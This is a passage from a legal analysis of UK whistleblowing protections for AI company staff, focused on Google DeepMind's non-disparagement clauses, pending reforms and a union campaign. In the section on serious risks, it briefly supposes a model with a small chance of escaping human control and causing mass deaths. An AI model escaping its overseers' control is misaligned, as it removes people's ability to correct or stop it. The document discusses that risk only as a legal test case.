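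Her third statement is "A military customer is using our AI in ways that break international law." On its own, this is closer to the allegation about the hospital than to the report of needles on the floor. A tribunal would want to know what the customer did and how she knew.

If she adds that she handled technical support requests showing that the customer used the system to select a working hospital as a target, she could reasonably believe that the information tended to show a crime. It is uncertain whether every breach of international law counts as a breach of a "legal obligation" under the Employment Rights Act 1996, because international law is not the law of any one country. But the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes the gravest war crimes punishable under British law, whoever commits them and wherever they happen. She could also rely on the danger to the patients, since the Employment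 Rights Act covers warnings about danger to the health or safety of "any individual".

However, stronger evidence of military wrongdoing is more likely to be secret. If British law made it a crime to disclose the support requests, her warning would not be protected. She could avoid that problem by relying only on public reporting, but she might then struggle to link Google's system to a particular attack. For instance, Breese reports that the Project Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from denying their services to particular Israeli government bodies. An engineer could repeat this accurately, and it matters to the public debate, but by itself it does not tend to show a crime or a danger.

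### Serious risks that may fall outside the test

Many AI researchers worry about disasters they consider possible but not probable. An engineer might think a new model has a 5% chance of escaping human control and causing mass deaths. Most people would want to hear about this, but the Act may not protect the engineer's warning. The model may comply with every law, and the Act refers to failures that have happened, are happening or are "likely".

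The Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" strictly in *Kraus v Penna* (2004). Kraus, a human resources consultant, had warned that a company's redundancy plans could expose it to legal claims. The tribunal held that the information had to tend to show that a breach of the law was more probable than not, and that a possibility was not enough. Under that test, a 5% chance of a future failure would be far too low.

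*Kraus* still appears to be the main authority on what "likely" means in section 43B, but it is not very secure. In *Babula*, the Court of Appeal overruled another part of the decision, which had required the legal obligation to exist in fact. The House of Lords later held, in *SCA Packaging v Boyle* (2009), that "likely" in disability discrimination law means "could well happen". When a dismissed whistleblower asks a tribunal for emergency relief, the word means a "pretty good chance of success", which is more demanding than a bare probability, as the tribunal explained in *Anna Mkhitaryan v University College London*. A higher court could therefore read "likely" more generously in section 43B without contradicting how judges read it elsewhere.

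Even if *Kraus* is right, it may matter less for safety warnings. The test in the Act is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, not whether they are likely to be harmed. A drunk driver endangers other people on every journey, even though most end without a crash. Similarly, an engineer could argue that a model with a 5% chance of causing mass deaths is certain to endanger people once the company deploys it. This is a good argument and fits the ordinary meaning of "endangered", but no reported case seems to have tested it on a catastrophic risk from AI.

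Releasing such a model might breach existing health and safety law. Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must avoid exposing the public to risks from their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in a cooling tower at the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors needed to prove only a possibility of danger to the public. An engineer could argue that carelessly releasing an AI model breaches the same duty. Courts do not appear to have applied the duty to AI models, and Google might reply that the law concerns physical workplaces and processes. But the engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the release breached the duty, and under *Babula* her belief could be reasonable even if she were wrong about the law.

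These arguments work best for a particular model and a mechanism the engineer can describe, and are much weaker for a system nobody has built. A researcher who expects AI to become uncontrollable in five years if companies stay on their present course would have to show that her information indicates a likely future danger. She may have only a theoretical argument and some worrying results from small experiments. Other experts will disagree with her, though disagreement alone does not make her belief unreasonable.

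Some of the most important concerns about AI do not involve physical danger, such as its effect on democracy, which one of the DeepMind employees who spoke to the Post mentioned. An AI company could gain enormous political influence, help a government watch its citizens under a lawful programme, or put many people out of work, without committing any listed failure. Section 43J would not override the non-disparagement clause for an employee who criticised these things, unless she also had evidence of a crime, a breach of a legal duty or another failure on the list.

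### Recent limits on confidentiality agreements

Parliament has restricted workplace secrecy several times since 2025, mainly to help victims of harassment and crime. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on these reforms, uses "NDA" broadly and expressly includes non-disparagement clauses. The new rules can therefore apply to the kind of clause that DeepMind's staff signed, but only for certain subjects.

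Three changes were already in force by early December 2026. Since 1 August 2025, universities and other higher education providers in England have been barred from using NDAs to silence complaints of harassment, bullying or sexual misconduct. NDAs signed since 1 October 2025 cannot stop victims and direct witnesses of crime from giving information to certain bodies for certain purposes, such as reporting the crime to the police. On 6 April 2026, sexual harassment was added to the list of failures in section 43B, as the law firm Weightmans confirms. Before then, workers could sometimes report it as whistleblowing, but only under another category, such as a danger to health.

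The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further by adding section 202A to the 1996 Act. This section voids any term that prevents a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination at work, or about how the employer responded. The government can exempt agreements that meet certain conditions, because some victims want confidentiality. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gave September 2027 as the starting date, but on 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, brought the change forward to January 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026).

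Section 202A will do little for the staff in the DeepMind dispute, even those with a complaint of harassment. The UK government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* factsheet states that the section applies only to agreements made after it takes effect, but the disputed clauses are in contracts that people have already signed. The section also covers only disclosures about harassment and discrimination, not warnings about AI risk, and it does not affect commercial confidentiality.

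A separate reform for victims of crime, also due in January, comes slightly closer to covering warnings about AI. In April the government planned to let victims and direct witnesses tell anyone about criminal conduct, for any purpose, despite an NDA. An engineer who directly witnessed a crime at an AI company might then be able to go to a newspaper without meeting the whistleblowing law's strict conditions for doing so. But releasing a risky model is not generally a crime, so the reform would add no protection for most warnings about AI.

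Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive whom Meta has pursued over her memoir, wants the government to go much further. In the Orwell lecture in London, she welcomed Burnham's announcement but asked for a retrospective ban, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. She also argued that people inside AI companies need protection from contracts that silence them, because Parliament, the press and the courts are "outside the building". Burnham's office has promised that its next step, in 2027, will deal with NDAs about harassment outside the workplace, including those that freelancers and fans sign.

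## Whom a worker may tell, and what happens if the employer retaliates

A worker with evidence of a danger can lose her legal protection by telling the wrong person. The *Employment Rights Act 1996* sets the fewest conditions for telling a lawyer or the employer, more for telling a regulator, and the strictest for telling a newspaper. This gives employers and regulators a chance to fix a problem before the public hears of it. DeepMind's staff want to speak in public, so they would have to meet the strictest conditions.

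### The conditions for each recipient

Every disclosure must first meet the main test in section 43B. The Act then adds conditions that depend on who receives it.

| Recipient | What the worker must also show |
|---|---|
| A lawyer (section 43D) | She gave the information in the course of getting legal advice |
| The employer (section 43C) | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person, meaning a regulator or other body on an official list (section 43F) | She reasonably believed that the failure fell within that body's field, and that her information and any allegation were substantially true |
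| Anyone else, including the press (section 43G) | She reasonably believed that it was all substantially true, did not act for personal gain, and acted reasonably in the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions: she reasonably expected her employer to punish her for telling it or a prescribed person; no prescribed person covers the failure and she reasonably expected her employer to hide or destroy evidence; or she had already told her employer or a prescribed person |
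| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious (section 43H) | She reasonably believed that it was all substantially true, did not act for personal gain, and acted reasonably in the circumstances |

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* originally required good faith as well. Parliament dropped that condition in 2013, but a tribunal can still cut a worker's compensation by up to 25% if she acted in bad faith.

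### Telling a lawyer or a manager

In the earlier example, an engineer's company knowingly released a model in April that had given testers instructions for making a nerve agent. She can tell a solicitor about this and share any confidential test results the solicitor needs to advise her, and the non-disparagement clause cannot prevent her from doing so. The solicitor must keep the conversation private and can tell her whether her warning is likely to qualify. This is the safest first step, although it does nothing about the model.

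An email to her manager is also protected without further conditions. It would help her later too, because a worker who has already told her employer meets one of the conditions for going to the press. But the email identifies her as the person with the complaint.

Google could make it easier for staff to take concerns outside the company. Under section 43C(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker who tells an outsider through a procedure that her employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. Google could, for instance, authorise staff to report dangerous test results to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Staff who did so would not have to meet the extra conditions for outside disclosures.

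### No AI safety body on the official list

The UK government's list of prescribed persons, as updated on 26 November 2025, includes no body responsible for AI safety. The AI Security Institute is not on it, although its staff are probably better placed than anyone else in government to judge whether a model gives real help with a nerve agent. If the engineer sent them her evidence without Google's authorisation, she would have to meet the same conditions as if she had sent it to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably find telling the institute more reasonable, but she could not be sure of that in advance.

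Several bodies on the list cover part of what AI companies do. Ofcom, the communications regulator, takes reports about online services under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Information Commissioner deals with data protection, and the Competition and Markets Authority deals with harm to consumers.

The closest matches for the nerve agent warning are the Health and Safety Executive and local councils, which both take reports about dangers that work poses to the public. Councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so the proper recipient might be the London borough where DeepMind has its offices.

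The engineer must reasonably believe that she has chosen the right body, so the law would probably protect her even if the Health and Safety Executive replied that AI models were outside its field. She must also reasonably believe that her report is substantially true. She would easily meet that requirement if she had read the test records herself, but much less easily if she had heard about them from a colleague. Protection does not guarantee that anyone will act on her report, and neither the Executive nor a borough council is likely to have staff who can evaluate an AI model.

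She could also go to a Member of Parliament. The current list mentions MPs without stating any limit, but *Blowing the whistle to a prescribed person*, a 2014 guide from BIS, then the business department, explains that they can receive disclosures about any matter the list covers. An MP can therefore hear about a danger to public safety on the same terms as a regulator. If nobody on the list covers the subject, the stricter conditions for other outsiders apply.

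MPs can question ministers, and nobody can sue them for what they say in Parliament, but they have no power to inspect a model. Members of the House of Lords have the same immunity but are not on the list. Peter Hain, a peer, named Sir Philip Green in Parliament in 2018 while a court order still prevented *The Telegraph* from doing so.

### Going to the press

Suppose the engineer emailed her manager in April and nothing had changed by June. Because she had already told her employer, she could approach a newspaper if that was reasonable. Under section 43G, a tribunal would judge this by considering who received the information, how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing. It would also consider whether her disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that Google owed to someone else, such as a customer, and how Google had responded to her email.

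Her case would be strong on these facts. It would be weaker if Google had told her it would fix the model within a week, since a tribunal might expect her to wait. A newspaper article that described the danger but left out the instructions would be far easier to defend than a post on X containing the question that produced them. Selling her story could also weaken her case, because it could count as acting for personal gain.

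If she had told nobody at Google, she could argue that she expected the company to punish her for raising the matter internally. This would be harder to argue after she had resigned, because Google could no longer dismiss her. She could also rely on section 43H, which covers "exceptionally serious" failures and does not require her to have told anyone first. The official guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* notes that the law does not define "exceptionally serious" and leaves the question to tribunals and courts. Knowingly releasing a model that could help make a chemical weapon would probably qualify. But an honest belief that the failure was serious enough would not protect her if the tribunal disagreed.

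The lack of an AI regulator makes public warnings more necessary. An airline engineer can report a faulty aircraft to an authority that can ground it. Britain has no regulator with equivalent powers over AI models, so publicity may be the only outside pressure that could persuade a company to withdraw a model.

Whether the law protects a public warning can also depend on whether the Health and Safety Executive's responsibility for public safety extends to AI models. One of the conditions in section 43G applies only if no prescribed person covers the failure. If the executive's responsibility does extend that far, an engineer who fears that Google will destroy evidence cannot use that condition. If it does not, she can, but a report to the executive would be less likely to be protected. No tribunal appears to have settled this, so she has to choose whom to tell without knowing the answer.

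A regulator's rules would also help a tribunal decide whether the worker had acted reasonably. The tribunal could consider whether the company had broken those rules and whether the regulator was already dealing with the problem. If her concern was about an AI model, the tribunal might have only the company's own safety policy and conflicting expert opinions to consider.

### Claims against an employer that retaliates

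A worker who has made a protected disclosure can claim for detriment, meaning any disadvantage her employer imposes because of the disclosure, such as a blocked promotion or a bad reference. If the employer dismisses her, she can claim unfair dismissal. Employees have this right from their first day.

Detriment and dismissal claims have different tests. A worker wins a detriment claim if the disclosure had more than a trivial influence on how the employer treated her, and the employer has to prove its reason for that treatment. In a dismissal claim, the disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal. The employer normally has to prove its reason if she has worked there for at least two years, but if she has worked there for less time, she has to prove that the disclosure was the reason.

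An employer can defend a dismissal by arguing that it objected to the worker's conduct, not her disclosure. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a bank had dismissed its head of internal audit for the way she criticised a colleague, not for her protected disclosures. Google could similarly argue that it dismissed an engineer for copying confidential files, even if it accepted that the law protected her warning.

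She may be able to avoid the stricter test by bringing a detriment claim against the manager who dismissed her. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2025 that a dismissed whistleblower can do this and that the employer is also liable for what the manager did. Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2025) explains that the court considered itself bound by an earlier decision and called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

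Compensation for a whistleblower's lost earnings has no upper limit, which matters at DeepMind because a researcher may lose a high salary and valuable shares. An employment tribunal can also award compensation for distress in a detriment claim. Each side usually pays its own legal costs, so a researcher will rarely have to pay Google's if she loses, but she will probably have to pay her own lawyers out of the award if she wins.

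A final hearing may be more than a year away. In the meantime, she can apply for interim relief, an order that continues her pay until the case ends. To get it, she must show early on that she has a "pretty good chance" of winning, but she does not have to repay the money if she later loses. She must apply within seven days after her dismissal, according to Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits*. In that week she would probably need to find a lawyer and gather her evidence, possibly without access to her work email.

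The deadline for an ordinary claim has risen from three months to six for events on or after 1 October 2026, as Thompsons' *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase* explains. Before making most claims, a worker must notify Acas, the state conciliation service, which can spend up to 12 weeks trying to arrange a settlement. In a case that Simmons & Simmons reported in November 2025, the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal had no power to hear a whistleblower's detriment claim because she had not followed the conciliation rules. A tribunal could still allow her to amend an existing claim.

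An engineer whose warning falls outside the whistleblowing law may still have an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. The tribunal would consider whether Google had acted reasonably in dismissing her, for example for breaking the non-disparagement clause. She currently needs two years' service to bring this claim, and the law caps her compensation. From 1 January 2027 the qualifying period falls to six months and the cap disappears, according to Withers' *Changes to unfair dismissal law* (2026). These changes could help DeepMind's current staff more than many of the reforms aimed at whistleblowers, because they do not depend on whether a criticism exposes one of the listed failures.

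Whistleblowing claims have increased sharply, according to *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026). Experts disagree about whether the cause is better channels for speaking up, poor corporate governance or AI tools that help people write complaints faster. The increase doesn't show how likely a claimant is to succeed. Even the success rate at final hearings would be a poor guide, because many claimants settle or withdraw before then.

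### Whether suing a former worker counts as retaliation

If Google sued a former engineer because of a protected disclosure, she might be unable to claim compensation for the harm the lawsuit caused her. Under English law, judicial proceedings immunity generally prevents people from suing over what others say or do during a legal case. The rule is meant to let people bring disputes to court without fear of a second lawsuit, but it can also protect an employer that sues to punish someone.

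Threats outside court may be easier to challenge. In *Derbyshire v St Helens* (2007), a council warned its school catering staff by letter that their equal pay claims could lead to job losses. The House of Lords upheld a finding that the letters were unlawful victimisation under sex discrimination law. An engineer could make a similar argument if Google sent her frightening letters that went beyond what it needed to protect its legal position.

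Section 43J could defeat Google's claim, but it would not compensate her for months of worry while the case went on.

### The DeepMind engineer's claim

The former DeepMind engineer who protested over Google's work for Israel is already trying to use these laws. Booth (2026) reported in *The Guardian* in May that the engineer had handed out flyers at the laboratory's London offices. In the flyers, which read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide", he asked colleagues whether their pay was worth it. He also emailed colleagues about Google's 2025 decision to drop its promise on weapons and surveillance, and urged them to join a union.

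The engineer says that he was acting as a whistleblower and that Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. He says Google laid him off in September 2025 after meetings with a manager. Google concluded that he had resigned, which he denies.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson said his account "does not accurately reflect the facts". Booth understood that Google's position was not to dismiss anyone for expressing opinions or for constructive discussion in line with company policy. Press accounts mention no hearing or ruling since then, so the claim still appears to be at an early stage.

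The whistleblowing part of his claim looks difficult. A tribunal may see the flyer as an allegation with too few facts behind it, though other messages he sent could supply some. The email about the weapons promise concerned a real event, but the change was already public, and dropping a voluntary promise is not generally unlawful. He would need to connect the change to a crime or another failure listed in whistleblowing law.

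He also has to show that he told the right people. Telling a colleague does not usually count as telling the employer. He could argue that flyers all over the office and emails on company systems were bound to reach Google's managers, or that he had also told them directly. If neither argument worked, he would have to meet the conditions for telling other outsiders.

The discrimination claim does not depend on these tests. The Equality Act 2010 protects serious and sincerely held philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. He would still have to show that Google acted because of his belief, and the company could reply that it objected only to how he campaigned. Before either dismissal claim could succeed, the tribunal would have to reject Google's view that he simply resigned.

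His case could show how far British law protects staff who campaign inside an AI company. It would be a poor guide to how the law would treat a researcher who reports a failed safety test to her manager, because her warning would contain specific facts and go to the right person.

### Proposals to change the law

The UK government is reviewing the whole whistleblowing framework. In April 2026 the employment minister Kate Dearden told Parliament that it would consult in the summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation did not open until 12 October and closes on 8 January 2027. It covers how the current law is working and how it might change, so any new legislation is probably still some way off.

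The consultation also covers a plan for the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major economic crime, to pay people for information. In *'Moral hazard'*, Ward-Brennan (2026) quotes Jo Mackie of the law firm Michelmores, who called the scheme "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question a paid whistleblower's motives. The scheme would also do little for most AI safety warnings. A researcher might qualify for payment if a company had defrauded investors by lying about its safety tests, but not merely because it had released a dangerous model.

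Other suggestions, which are not government policy, would help AI staff more. They appear in *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a study by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton that the Department for Business and Trade published in July 2025. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review* lists several, including making employers pay the legal costs of whistleblowers who win, and reversing the burden of proof. The study's *Appendices A to K* add stronger protection for people who talk to journalists and wider access to interim relief.

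Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill* discusses an amendment to the bill that the House of Lords proposed in 2025 to improve protection for whistleblowers. Campaigners wanted employers to have a duty to investigate workers' concerns, but Parliament left it out of the final Act. Such a duty would have given the engineer a stronger reason to raise her concerns with her manager first.

Some campaigners want an Office of the Whistleblower, an independent body that would take reports, set standards and act against employers that retaliate. Susan Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, has introduced bills to create one, but none has become law. AI staff could report to the office when no regulator covers their concern, but it would need technical help to judge a warning about a model's abilities.

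Adding the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons would be much quicker, because ministers can change the list by order, without a new Act. Staff could then take evidence of a dangerous model to people who understand it, without first having to justify going to an outsider. The main objection is that the institute relies heavily on companies' willingness to let it test their models, and they might become less open with a body that also received complaints from their staff. The institute also has no power to take a model off the market, so a researcher might still go to the press if it could not act on their warning.

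## What Google has promised and changed

Google could settle most of the dispute without waiting for Parliament. By early December 2026 it had given an assurance about former staff and changed new recruits' contracts, but had not announced any change to the older contracts.

### The assurance about former staff

A Google executive gave UK staff an assurance about the clause in the first week of November, and press accounts paraphrase it differently. Breese writes that Google "will not" enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. International Business Times reports Google as saying that it does not enforce such restrictions, while The A.V. Club reports that it doesn't plan to. The difference would matter to a lawyer because "will not" is a promise, while "does not" describes a practice and "doesn't plan to" describes an intention that could change.

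The subheading of Breese's *‘Nice face of the devil’* (2026) presents Sofia Liguori's resignation as the cause of a U-turn by Google. The timing supports the idea that she influenced Google, but "U-turn" may be too strong. Press accounts mention no lawsuit under the clause, so the executive may have been announcing Google's existing practice.

The assurance still has practical value. A former engineer who is deciding whether to talk to a journalist can now point to a public statement by the company, and Google would look dishonest if it sued her anyway.

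### Whether Google could go back on its word

English courts sometimes hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract, even if nobody gave anything in return. Lawyers call this promissory estoppel. In the best-known case, *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war, when many were empty. The judge, Alfred Denning, allowed the landlord to charge the full rent once the flats had filled up again, but said it could not have claimed the other half for the war years.

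To use this defence, a former engineer would have to show that Google clearly promised not to enforce the clause, that she acted on the promise, and that it would be unfair to let Google break it. Suppose she left DeepMind in 2025, read about the assurance in November 2026 and gave a critical interview a week later. If Google sued her over the interview, she would have a good defence, provided the court accepted that Google had made a clear promise. Google might reply that the executive was addressing current staff, not her, but this argument would be fairly weak because Google gave The Washington Post a similar statement for publication.

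Liguori has less protection for what she said in October, because she gave her first interviews before the assurance and could not have relied on it. Google would normally have six years to sue her for breach of contract, or twelve if she signed the contract as a deed. A lawsuit nevertheless looks unlikely, and a judge would probably hesitate to grant an injunction to a company that had told its staff it did not enforce the clause. She has more protection for anything she said after the announcement, including part of her interview with Breese.

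Promissory estoppel often gives only temporary protection. In *Tool Metal v Tungsten Electric* (1955), a patent owner had stopped claiming certain payments from a manufacturer during the war. The House of Lords accepted that it could resume claiming them if it gave reasonable notice. Google could similarly announce next year that it would enforce the clause from a certain date. The engineer would still have a defence for her earlier interview, but perhaps not for one she gave after that date.

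A colleague who had resigned because of the assurance would have a stronger argument against such an announcement. Courts are less willing to let a company withdraw a promise when the person who relied on it cannot return to her old position, and she could not simply take her job back. It is hard to predict whether a court would treat the promise as permanent for that reason.

Google might also waive a breach, for instance by telling Liguori that it would take no action over her BBC interview. But a company that waives one breach can usually still object to the next. Waiver and estoppel would help a former employee defend a lawsuit, but she would still have to go through it, and neither would normally let her claim damages from Google for breaking its word.

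### Deleting the term instead

If Google and an employee signed an amendment deleting the ban on disparagement from her contract, there would be no promise to interpret or for a future executive to withdraw. The employee would also not need to prove that she had relied on one.

A spoken assurance might not change the contract, because many employment contracts require changes to be in writing. In *MWB v Rock Advertising* (2018), a company renting office space said it had orally agreed a new payment schedule with the owner. The Supreme Court held that the new schedule was not binding, because the contract required changes to be in writing and signed. It is unclear whether DeepMind's contracts contain a similar requirement.

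English courts do not generally enforce a promise made for nothing in return, and a person who left years ago gives Google nothing new for releasing her from the non-disparagement clause. A deed solves this small technical problem, because courts enforce a promise in a deed without such an exchange. Google could use a deed poll, which only one side signs, to release every current and former employee at once, without tracing people who had left or waiting for their signatures.

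OpenAI sent many of its former employees written releases in 2024, so a large AI company can do this when it wants to.

### Who is free to speak

The change for new recruits is firmer than the assurance because it is in the contract. Radar Digital reports that Google removed the part that extended the ban beyond employment. The A.V. Club says more broadly that Google is removing the "NDA" from new contracts, which could suggest that new recruits are free to criticise the company while they work there. Radar Digital's narrower account is probably right, as International Business Times UK also describes the change as an end to restrictions after employment.

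| Person | While working at Google | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee with an older contract | No longer applies | The ban remains in the contract, but Google says it does not enforce it |
| Current employee with an older contract | The ban applies | The ban remains in the contract, but Google says it does not enforce it |
| New recruit | A ban appears to apply | No ban |

Neither of Google's steps lets a current employee criticise the company in public. The whistleblowing law still protects some warnings, but an engineer would have to resign before making any other criticism in public. She would lose her salary and her access to information about the company's work. Her knowledge would also go out of date quickly, since Google releases new models every few months or even weeks.

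A ban on criticism that ends with the job is much easier to defend than one that lasts for life. Employers can reasonably expect some loyalty from people they are paying, and under English law employment contracts already include an implied duty of loyalty. Google could probably discipline an engineer for publicly attacking Gemini even if her contract did not mention criticism, so deleting the clause would not by itself protect current staff.

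### The report that Google may amend the older contracts

On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that the company was "looking to retroactively amend" the lifelong non-disparagement clauses in its employment contracts. This would meet the staff's main demand, but the evidence is weak. Steinhorn interviewed Liguori and two anonymous employees who support the campaign for a union, and she quotes nobody from Google on the subject. No other outlet appears to have confirmed the report.

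Her sources may well know what managers are discussing. They also have a reason to present the company as giving way, since she attributes the change to Liguori's campaigning and a union vote was approaching. But the report is plausible, because Google has already dropped the lifetime ban for new recruits and says it does not use the old one, so it would gain little by keeping it.

But "looking to" amend a contract is not a commitment, and Steinhorn does not describe the new wording. If Google only gave current staff the terms it now offers new recruits, they would know for certain what they could say after leaving, but still could not criticise the company while they worked there. People who have already left would gain nothing unless Google released them too.

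### Google's internal channels

Google's other answer is that staff can be heard without going outside the company. A spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as The A.V. Club reports, and the company points to its internal channels for raising concerns. There is a reasonable case for using these channels first, because colleagues may know about a safeguard that the worried researcher has not seen, and they can fix a problem before anyone outside learns how to exploit it. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish article sympathetic to the staff, also notes that employees who criticise their employer can misjudge a risk or lack the full context.

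Google staff can raise concerns through the company's general compliance system. Under Google's code of conduct, they can go to their manager, a human resources representative or the Ethics & Business Integrity team. They can also use the Alphabet Helpline, which is open to employees, temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns. The helpline accepts anonymous reports, but the company cannot contact anonymous reporters, so they have to check back for any questions.

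Staff can write to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board to complain of misconduct by the chief executive or another very senior manager. They can do this anonymously by posting a letter to California. Google prohibits retaliation against anyone who reports a concern or takes part in an investigation.

These channels have legal value in Britain. If an engineer used the helpline to report that managers had knowingly released a dangerous model, this would probably count as a disclosure to her employer, the easiest kind to protect. But if she reported anonymously and Google later blocked her promotion, she would have to show that the people responsible knew or believed the report was hers, though in a small team they might easily guess.

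The code also states that staff can always report a suspected violation of law to a government agency. An engineer who took evidence of a crime to the AI Security Institute could argue that she was following a procedure authorised by the code, so the law should treat her as having told her employer. Google might answer that the code only restates rights that staff already have.

The helpline is less clearly suited to many worries about AI, because the code invites staff to report suspected violations of the code itself, other Google policies or the law. An engineer who believed that Google's safety thresholds were too lax would be objecting to the policy rather than reporting a violation of it. She could still raise this with her manager, but it is unclear who would have to answer her.

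Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which it says monitors new risks, reviews ethics and safety assessments, and puts safeguards in place (Google DeepMind, 2025). The description covers how the company examines its models but does not mention a way for a researcher to bring a complaint to the council or appeal its decisions.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, reported in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of its safety assessment of AI companies, that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why. Google did give the institute more details in a survey, including how it investigates reports and protects confidentiality. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024 and Anthropic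 was about to publish its own.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, argues that without published policies nobody can check whether the channels are safe. It cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This shows that reporting internally does not guarantee safety, but it does not prove that doing so is more dangerous than going to a regulator. Among successful whistleblowers to the commission in 2021, 75% had also reported internally first, so most victims of retaliation would probably come from that group anyway.

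### What happened to people who used them

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, the researcher who resigned over the Pentagon contract, says he sent his alternative proposal for the contract to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Turner says Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but that it then received no attention until Google signed the deal. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and largely ignored his warnings that it would.

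Liguori makes a similar complaint about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She told ETTE Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company in advance that the contract could facilitate human rights violations. She says Google was advised to withhold AI tools and to write its AI principles into the contract.

Both accounts come from people who lost an argument, and a company can listen to a warning and reasonably reject it. They also concern military and political decisions, so they are weak evidence of how Google would treat a report of a failed safety test. Still, Turner reached the head of the laboratory and could not get a substantive answer, and most staff could expect less than that.

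The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections. Those conflicts make it harder for staff to trust a general promise of open dialogue.

Blueprint for Free Speech reported that Google decided to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind. This may have weakened the informal routes for raising concerns. A researcher with doubts about a model could previously take them to specialists in the same laboratory, but may now have to approach global affairs, a division whose work includes defending the company to governments.

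The move could also help, because the team no longer answers to the people trying to release Gemini models quickly. It should not affect the formal reporting channels, since Google's code does not list the team among them. Only the researchers could say whether they still talk to the team as freely as before.

### What a complete repair would contain

Google could give staff most of what they want with a few documents:

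- **A permanent release.** A deed would remove the ban after employment for everyone who has signed it, including people who have left. It would also cover criticism they have already made, and any similar promise in a settlement or share agreement.
- **An exception for current staff.** The contract would let them raise concerns about AI risk outside the company without being punished for criticising it, while Google kept its protection for trade secrets and security details.
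- **A clear statement of legal rights.** Staff would read in the contract itself that neither a confidentiality clause nor a non-disparagement clause can stop a protected disclosure.
- **A named outside recipient.** Google would authorise staff to take safety evidence to the AI Security Institute, including evidence of dangers that break no law.
- **A published whistleblowing policy.** It would cover AI risks as well as misconduct, set deadlines for a reply, and be open to former staff. California already requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for certain serious risks.

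The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) includes several of these among its criteria for a good policy. Another criterion is that the policy protects staff who responsibly go to the media after internal and regulatory channels have failed, or when the public faces imminent or manifest danger.

Google would give up very little by granting the release if it really does not intend to sue its former staff. The exception for current staff is a much larger concession, because Google would have to keep employing people who publicly said that its models were unsafe, including some who were wrong.

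## Whether a union could change the contracts

If Google does not amend the older contracts voluntarily, staff could try to force the change through a union. Two unions have asked a state body to require Google to bargain with them. Even if they succeed, the law would require Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over a ban on criticism. The unions would have to persuade Google to discuss the clause or pressure it with a strike.

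### A campaign that grew out of the weapons promise

Union organising at Google's British offices began with ordinary workplace complaints. By August 2024, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) were seeking recognition across Google UK, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* (2024). Unite cited the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and disciplinary procedures. The two unions then applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that rules on union recognition, which opened a page for the case, *CAC Outcome*, in November 2025. The application had not succeeded by May 2026, when Google told Nolan that it had no recognised union in the UK.

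The DeepMind campaign, by contrast, began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise on weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. In May 2026, days after Google signed the Pentagon contract, the CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition. The vote is weak evidence of support across the laboratory, because only existing union members could take part and press accounts do not say how many there were.

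Google refused the request on 19 May but offered talks through the conciliation service Acas. The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to staff who oppose a union as well as those who want one. The two unions applied to the committee on 12 November.

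The campaigners want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, restore its promise on weapons, create an independent ethics body and give individuals a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn would use that right mainly to refuse work on technology that lets armies automate killing or governments carry out surveillance. Sofia Liguori took part in the union campaign before she resigned, but no account of its demands mentions the non-disparagement clause. The unions could easily add the clause to their demands.

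### Where the application stands

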